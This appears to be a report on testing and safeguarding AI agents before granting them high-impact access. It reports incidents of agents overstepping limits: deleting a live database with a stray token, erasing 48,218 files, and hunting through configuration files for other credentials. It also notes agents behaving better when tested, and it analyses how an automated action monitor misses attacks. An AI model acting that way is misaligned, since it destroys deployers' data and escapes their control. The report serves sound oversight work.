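Results can differ between businesses as well as between tasks. The ThinkingBox benchmark has about 100 tasks for each of five companies. Milletarì and Kundu reanalysed its results for a Qwen model before and after extra training, which raised the model's average success rate by 14.5 points at the bank but by only 3.9 points at the retailer. A deployer in another business can't assume that either figure applies, even though each is based on about 100 tasks.

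### Failure rates too low to test

For some systems, the tolerable failure rate is so low that no practical test can show that the system meets it. Butler and Finelli considered flight-control software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One copy of such software would run for about 10 billion hours, or over a million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would shorten the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, but one failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

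*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that Littlewood and Strigini made a similar argument the same year. In the Bayesian form of the argument, an assessor with no useful prior knowledge who has seen software run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give it about an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The assessor can be confident about a million hours after so short a test only if they were nearly that confident beforehand.

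Driverless cars face the same problem. In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to test those rates.

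Most office agents are closer to the crashes than to the deaths. A tolerable failure rate of 0.01% is strict by the standards of agent benchmarks but very lenient compared with flight control. Butler and Finelli also made an exception for systems that seldom have to act but that engineers can test quickly, which fits agents fairly well. If each test took a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs per second would need over a million years of testing, while one that receives a single input per month would need 16 days. They doubted that engineers could test many such systems this quickly, because someone has to check each answer. Each test of an agent takes minutes rather than a fraction of a second, but a program can often check whether the right files are still there.

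The limit applies again when the possible loss grows. If the same agent could destroy something worth $20 million, the tolerable failure rate would be one in a million, and the test would need about 3 million attempts without a failure.

### What prior evidence can add

Deployers usually know something about an agent before they test it, and Bayesian methods let them use that knowledge. But an ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people can justify a prior in that much detail, and when a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on those details.

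Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In the version presented by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states one main belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at or below this target." The method then considers every prior consistent with that belief and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. Let c be the prior confidence, t the target rate and q the highest rate the assessor can tolerate. After n attempts without a failure, the assessor can be at least this confident that the true rate is no higher than q:

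c × (1 - t)^n / (c × (1 - t)^n + (1 - c) × (1 - q)^n)

The formula effectively assumes that the system either just meets its target or is just bad enough to be unacceptable, the two cases that are hardest to tell apart.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the driverless cars. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. One who was only 10% confident would need 476 million. If we apply the formula to the database agent, with a tolerable rate of 0.01% and a target 100 times lower, the results are:

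| Prior confidence that the agent meets the target | Failure-free attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7,500 |
| 50% | about 30,000 |
| 10% | about 52,000 |

Prior evidence shortens this test only if it makes the deployer more than about 50% confident that the system meets a very demanding target, and a demonstration can't do that. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops the car. The method also requires much more testing once failures occur. In an example with 43 deaths, it required 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion under the standard approach.

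Someone who gives an agent a standing permission may care less about the agent's failure rate than about the probability that it will complete the next thousand tasks without a disaster. Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive worst-case values for this kind of probability in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

### What official guidance asks for

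In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which advises organisations to gather evidence before giving agents high-impact permissions. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies recommend comprehensive testing, progressive deployment and strict control of privileges. They also want a person to approve high-impact actions, and CyberScoop reports that they leave it to the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. For repetitive tasks, the guidance advises organisations to consider alternatives that may carry less risk than an agent.

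In January 2026, Singapore launched a framework for AI agents from its media and technology regulator, IMDA. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. The framework asks organisations to test an agent's safety and reliability before deployment, including how accurately it carries out tasks. It also recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that oversight still works. The audits are sensible, given that most testers in the experiment Anthropic commissioned approved a planted dangerous command.

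None of these recommendations specifies a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of attempts. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026), the main American and European texts don't either. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, calls for documented test sets and metrics but doesn't define how much testing is enough. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to maintain a quality management system. It also requires some providers of general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but sets no threshold. Those duties apply to the companies that supply AI, so they would not determine how much a firm like PocketOS must test an agent it had bought.

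El Filali and Bedar attribute this restraint to how quickly evaluation methods are changing. Another good reason not to set a universal number is that the tolerable failure rate depends on the possible loss. A limit of 0.01% suits a $200,000 database, but it is needlessly strict for a folder with a good backup and far too lenient for a system that could kill someone. Regulators could still require deployers to write down the failure rate they are accepting and the number of test attempts that supports it. Without such a rule, a company that ran five tests and one that ran 30,000 can both call their testing comprehensive.

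### Models that change before the tests finish

The main practical objection is that suppliers replace models too quickly for long tests to be useful. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 about two months after its September results for GPT-6 Astra. A company that gives an agent 100 real tasks a day would need 300 days to reach 29,956 attempts, and by then the supplier might have released several newer versions of the model.

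This is a strong objection to waiting for evidence from ordinary use, but automated tests can be much faster. Suppose each attempt takes ten minutes and costs $1 in computing. A thousand copies running in parallel would finish about 30,000 attempts in five hours, for about $30,000. An agent that saves $20 per task would recover that cost in 1,500 tasks. A company with only a few hundred tasks would lose money on the test, so it might have to rely on shared results from a supplier or an independent evaluator.

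Simulation is useful only if it reproduces the conditions that cause failures. Zhao and colleagues report that Waymo had driven over 20 million miles on public roads and over 10 billion in simulation by 2020, but they would give simulated evidence weight only to the extent that people can trust the simulation. For the 48,218 deleted files, a full copy of the computer would have included the folders that pointed elsewhere on the disk, but a simplified test environment might not have. Agents may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested.

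Deployers can shorten the test further by starting each attempt just before the dangerous step. If only one task in 100 reaches a point where the agent might delete a database, a 1% failure rate at that point corresponds to 0.01% over all tasks. The deployer can then run 299 tests from that point instead of 29,956 complete tasks. To do this, the deployer must know where the dangerous steps are and have a good estimate of how often the agent reaches them. Nobody at PocketOS would have started a test at the point where an agent doing routine work found a token for managing web domains. Deployers therefore need to test a broad sample of complete tasks as well as the known dangerous steps.

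Evidence about an old model can also carry over to its replacement, but how much depends on the assessor's confidence that the replacement is no worse. Zhao and colleagues considered a car whose first version had completed the 69 million miles it needed. If the assessor was 99% confident that the new version was no worse, the new version would need another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it would need about 170 million, more than the first version did, because the assessor had strong independent reasons to trust the first version but not the second. Scaled to the database agent, these figures are about 2,100 and 19,000 attempts.

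99% confidence may be too high, even though new models are usually better on average. OpenAI's own comparison found that GPT-5.6 Sol took severe misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, so a deployer who assumed the newer model was at least as safe would have been wrong about the failures that mattered most.

Evidence about safeguards outside the model stays valid longer. A mail server that rejects every request for permanent deletion will still reject them after the agent is replaced. The deployer still needs to check the safeguard against each new model, because changing the main system changes which failures the safety system has to handle, as Zhao and colleagues point out about cars. For example, a more capable agent might find another set of credentials that the server accepts.

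Safeguards can also reduce how much testing the agent itself needs. If a tested backup cuts the cost of an erased database from $200,000 to $2,000, the tolerable failure rate rises from 0.01% to 1%, and the required number of failure-free attempts falls from 29,956 to 299. A deployer could repeat a test of that size for every new model, as long as the agent cannot delete the backup.

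## Granting access in stages and limiting the damage

A deployer who is still unsure about an agent after testing it can grant part of the permission, watch what happens and widen it later. The deployer can also change the systems around the agent so that its mistakes do less damage. Both help because some losses can't be reversed, even though the deployer can revoke a permission at any time.

### The value of waiting

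Economists first studied this kind of decision in wilderness conservation. A government can wait a year to dam a valley, but it can't restore the valley after damming it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the chance of learning more makes it more valuable to leave such land alone for now, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. Henry published a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. The OECD calls this extra value quasi-option value, and notes that it arises only when a decision involves uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

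Suppose a deployer plans to use an agent for 12 months. There is a 90% chance that the agent is safe and earns $5,000 a month, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous, earns nothing and causes a $200,000 loss. If the deployer supervised the agent for the first month, they would earn nothing that month, but they would learn whether the agent is safe before any damage occurs.

| Plan | If the agent is safe | If it is dangerous | Expected value |
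|---|---|---|---|
| Grant access now | $60,000 | -$200,000 | $34,000 |
| Supervise for a month, then decide | $55,000 | $0 | $49,500 |
| Wait a month, learn nothing, then grant access | $55,000 | -$200,000 | $29,500 |

The supervised month is worth $15,500 more than immediate access because it avoids an expected loss of $20,000 and gives up $4,500 in expected earnings. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains how these amounts relate. Quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who is going to wait anyway. Here it is $20,000, the difference between the last two rows. A deployer should decide by the net value of waiting, $15,500, because it includes the cost of the delay.

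If the possible loss were below $45,000, the deployer would do better to grant access at once. If a tested backup cut the possible loss to $2,000, the supervised month would waste $4,300.

The choice also depends on how confident the deployer is that the agent is safe. A supervised month is worth more than immediate access whenever the chance that the agent is dangerous exceeds about 2.4%. If an impressive demonstration raised the deployer's confidence from 90% to 98%, immediate access would seem to be worth $54,800 and the supervised month $53,900, so the deployer would skip the month. One fair success doesn't justify nearly that much extra confidence.

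The example assumes, optimistically, that a month of supervision always reveals whether the agent is dangerous. The month is worth its cost only if it exposes a dangerous agent at least 22.5% of the time. If the only warning is the agent's attempt at the destructive action, and that attempt is equally likely to come in any of the 12 months, one month has only a 1 in 12 chance of exposing it. The plan is then worth about $31,200, which is less than the value of granting access now. Supervision therefore has to include the conditions in which the agent is likely to fail, such as a full-sized mailbox, rather than leave them to chance.

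Further information becomes less valuable as evidence accumulates, so this argument does not justify waiting forever, even though another month would always teach the deployer something. Suppose each supervised month has a 50% chance of exposing a dangerous agent. After one clean month, the chance that the agent is dangerous is 5.3%, and a second month is only just worth its cost. After two clean months, the chance is 2.7%. A third month would cost about $4,900 in expected earnings to avoid about $2,700 in expected losses, so the deployer should stop waiting.

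### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Staged access is permission that widens in steps as evidence accumulates and narrows after a failure. In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot of this kind with Nolla Health, a start-up whose AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The system then issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews them afterwards, until about the 500th patient. After that, a physician checks weekly samples.

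Accounts of the details differ. According to the company's announcement, quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two physicians independently approve each early prescription, and 10% are sampled monthly in the final stage. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser says the middle stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would end it at about the 600th.

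If a system has no serious failures with its first 100 patients, the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3%. After 500 patients without a serious failure, the bound is about 0.6%. A system that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would still have a 61% chance of seriously harming none of its first 500.

Physicians can stop dangerous prescriptions in the first stage, so the adverse events recorded then depend on both the physicians' performance and the system's. To assess the system alone, the state needs to count the prescriptions that would have done serious harm if nobody had stopped them.

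A 0.6% rate of serious harm would be unacceptable for an acne cream, so most of the reassurance has to come from other sources, mainly the limits on what the system can do. It chooses from treatment plans that people approved in advance, and it can't prescribe oral medicines or treat severe acne. Doctors also know a great deal about the creams in those plans. The system is therefore more like an agent with a narrow permission and a good backup than one with access to a company's only database.

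According to ABC News, the first two stages last at least four and eight weeks. To advance to the next stage, the system must agree with physicians 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. These conditions are better than relying on a general impression that things are going well, but the agreement figure is hard to interpret, as an earlier pilot in the state shows.

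In that pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review renewals before they are issued for the first 250 patients and after they are issued for the next 1,000. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended.

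That would fail Nolla's 95% test. But according to slides from the State of Utah, the reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, so a system that prescribed perfectly might fail the test too. A system could also pass with 95 sensible prescriptions and five dangerous ones. Reviewers need to record how much harm each disagreement could have caused. Utah examined this potential harm for Doctronic and judged the risks generally mild.

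Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, and the state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that designs like this let human review become episodic instead of continuous. That accurately describes the final stage. If physicians see 10% of cases, a mistake repeated in seven prescriptions has only about an even chance of appearing in their sample. Nolla's physicians also review every case with a side effect or an escalation, which should catch the mistakes that patients notice.

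Continuous review isn't necessarily much better, however, if the reviewer has approved hundreds of similar cases and stopped reading them closely. The stronger objection to late, sampled review is that it comes after the action. If a physician spots an error a week later, the patient can stop using the cream, but a reviewer who finds a deleted database a week later may be too late to recover it.

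### What should send an agent back a stage

Doctronic's agreement has rules for loosening review but none for returning to an earlier stage. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the state can ask for a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. Either side can also end the agreement at any time. A regulator with only these options may hesitate to act on an early warning, because cancelling a whole programme over one odd prescription seems excessive. Utah has taken at least one milder step, removing a drug from Doctronic's approved list, according to the slides.

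A deployer can avoid that hesitation by writing the rule before granting access. The simplest rule is to return the agent to full supervision after one serious failure. Over 500 cases, this rule would catch 99% of agents that fail one time in 100, and would wrongly send back about 5% of agents that fail one time in 10,000. In the 12-month example, a mistaken return to supervision costs $5,000 for each month it lasts, far less than a $200,000 loss.

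A failure that somebody stopped, such as a destructive command that a reviewer happened to catch, should count as much as one that got through, because the agent made the same mistake. The agent should also return to an earlier stage of access when it gets a new model, new instructions or a new tool.

Claude Code's auto mode blocks actions that look dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Three mistaken blocks in a row would be very rare if the mistakes were independent, so this rule mostly catches agents that keep trying to do something they shouldn't. It can't stop a single destructive command that auto mode fails to block.

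### Making mistakes smaller or reversible

Changes to the surrounding systems protect the deployer even when the agent fails, but each one covers only some failures.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed deletion | A wrong deletion that someone notices in time | Unnoticed deletions, overwritten records, payments and messages |
| Backups under separate credentials | Destruction of everything the agent can reach | Work since the last copy, and errors already in the backup |
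| Narrow, short-lived tokens | Use of a stray credential for an unrelated purpose | Misuse of access that the job really needs |
| Separate test and live systems | Mistakes during development and rehearsal | Mistakes in live work, and hidden links between the systems |
| Caps on volume | A rapid series of small harmful actions | One very large action, and slow losses below the cap |

Delayed deletion is often the easiest of these to add. The provider hides the data before erasing it, as Railway now does for 48 hours when a customer's agent deletes a volume. The delay has to be longer than people take to notice the deletion. If an agent deletes a volume at six o'clock on a Friday evening, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, before most staff are back at work. The delay also has to apply to every deletion command, because otherwise an agent could avoid it by calling one that erases data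 immediately.

A backup helps only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. Separate credentials would have kept PocketOS's recent backups out of the agent's reach, but the company would still have lost whatever it had recorded since the last protected copy. Backups also offer little protection against errors that go unnoticed. If an agent enters wrong prices for a month, the recent backups will contain them too, and restoring an older copy would erase a month of correct work. A company that has never restored from its backup doesn't know whether the backup works, as the producers of *The Challenge Sverige* discovered when the backup of their edit failed.

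Narrow, short-lived tokens deal with the other half of the PocketOS case, the stray token. A token that could only manage web domains couldn't have deleted the volume, and one that expired after an hour would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar incident inside the company, in which an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens without asking anyone. But an expiry time does little to limit damage while a token is valid. A narrow token wouldn't have protected Yue either, because her agent needed some power to change her mailbox in order to tidy it.

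Separating test systems from live ones is standard practice, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lists it among the protections Nolla must put in place where they apply. But the separation can be weaker than it looks. In the case of the 48,218 deleted files, folders in the test copy pointed back to the live project. An agent also eventually needs access to live data to be useful in live work, so separation only postpones some of the risk.

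Caps limit how much an agent can do before someone intervenes. The agent deleted the 48,218 files in 103 seconds. A cap of 100 deletions a minute would have limited it to at most 200 in that time. If nobody had noticed, it would still have deleted all the files in about eight hours, so a cap needs an alarm. A cap must also limit the right quantity. Limiting the number of commands would not have protected PocketOS, which needed a limit on how much data one command could destroy.

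These measures work best together, provided they don't fail for the same reason. Suppose delayed deletion and the backup each fail to save the data in one case out of ten. If the two failures are independent, the company loses its data in one case out of 100, and the expected cost of a $200,000 deletion falls to $2,000. But if one administrator's password controls both measures, an agent that finds the password can defeat both, and the second measure adds much less protection than it would if the failures were independent.

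None of this reverses a payment to a stranger or an email that the recipient has read. For those actions, the deployer needs a check before the agent acts.

### People and software as checks on single actions

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment comparing two candidates for that check, a person who approves each action and a program that screens it. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with an agent in a dedicated environment and answered its permission prompts. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm because only the text had changed.

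The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. If both had to approve every action, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so adding a person who clicks through prompts gained almost nothing over the automated check alone.

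The testers had less reason to be careful than real users, since the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more attentive than a developer working alone. The experiment also didn't measure how often the testers or the automated check blocked harmless commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier test did measure this for the automated check, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' work.

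The dangerous commands in the experiment were also obvious. In the earlier test, Anthropic used 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat a request to clean up proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history, or treat approval of one action as covering a similar one later. Deployers make a similar mistake when they treat one success as grounds for a standing permission.

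The check is also limited by the information it receives. The version in the earlier test received the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Anthropic left these out so that neither the agent's arguments nor text on a malicious web page could lead it to approve a command. Without them, though, the check may have no information about whether a volume holds the only backup. Anthropic has since added some context, such as whether a project has unsaved changes.

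Applying these rates to the agent from the earlier example gives a rough idea of what they are worth. That agent saves $20 per task but erases a $200,000 database once in 2,000 tasks.

| Check before each action | Dangerous commands stopped | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $100 |
| Testers in the experiment | 13.6% | $86 |
| Auto mode, 52 real cases | 83% | $17 |
| Auto mode, experiment | 89% | $11 |

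If these rates applied to erasures, the automated check would turn an agent that loses a lot of money into a slightly profitable one, and approval prompts would make little difference. But at a miss rate of 30%, near the top of the plausible range from the real cases, the expected loss would be $30 per task and the agent would lose money again. The tested backup in the same example would help more than any of these checks, because it would cut the expected loss to $1 per task.

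### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

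This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. People doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions by hand, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. For example, if each mode had 24 seriously harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Ruling this out would require the number of flagged sessions and the total number of sessions in each mode, which Anthropic's article doesn't give.

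Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, because agents that run for hours without interruption do more work for customers. It reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. But it also published the 17% miss rate and described auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. It also let Apollo Research, an outside safety company, write artificial attacks to find weaknesses in the check. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%.

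The experiment, in which Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, is convincing evidence that routine approval prompts are a poor safeguard. It doesn't show that careful human review is a poor one too, and Anthropic still recommends such review for high-stakes changes to live systems. An engineer who reviews one database change a week, knows which database it affects and will have to repair any damage is in a different situation from a tester answering the fiftieth prompt of a session.

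It is uncertain how much better the engineer would do. Even early in a session, the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so reducing the number of prompts probably isn't enough. The request should also make the danger hard to overlook. It could identify the data the agent is about to delete, give the age of the newest tested backup, and require the reviewer to type the database's name instead of clicking a button.

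### What the safeguards cost

Every safeguard has drawbacks for the deployer. A month of supervision delays the agent's earnings, and Nolla's patients have to wait for a physician's approval that the company expects to become unnecessary. Delayed deletion uses storage. Narrow tokens break jobs that need slightly more access than anyone foresaw, and people who tire of these failures may create a broad token to avoid them. Frequent approval prompts are a particularly bad tradeoff because they take up hours of attention and protect much less as people get used to them.

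Automated checks interrupt less. If they wrongly block 0.4% of actions, an agent that takes 500 checked actions will be wrongly blocked about twice, and it can usually find another way to continue. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block of some kind.

Safeguards can also make people careless. A deployer who knows that software is checking the agent may stop watching it, give it harder jobs or put off fixing the backups. But if the check stops 89% of erasures, this carelessness would have to lead to about nine times as many attempts to cancel the benefit. The 25% increase in output that Anthropic reports is much smaller than that. The danger is greater when a deployer uses the check to justify a new kind of access, because moving the agent from a copied folder to the only customer database can multiply the possible loss by far more than nine.

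Deployers can also misjudge a safeguard, just as they can misjudge an agent. Someone who sees auto mode block one dangerous command learns very little about how many it misses. Deployers can test auto mode by planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands and counting how many get through. They can test their backups by periodically deleting a test database and checking whether anyone can restore it.
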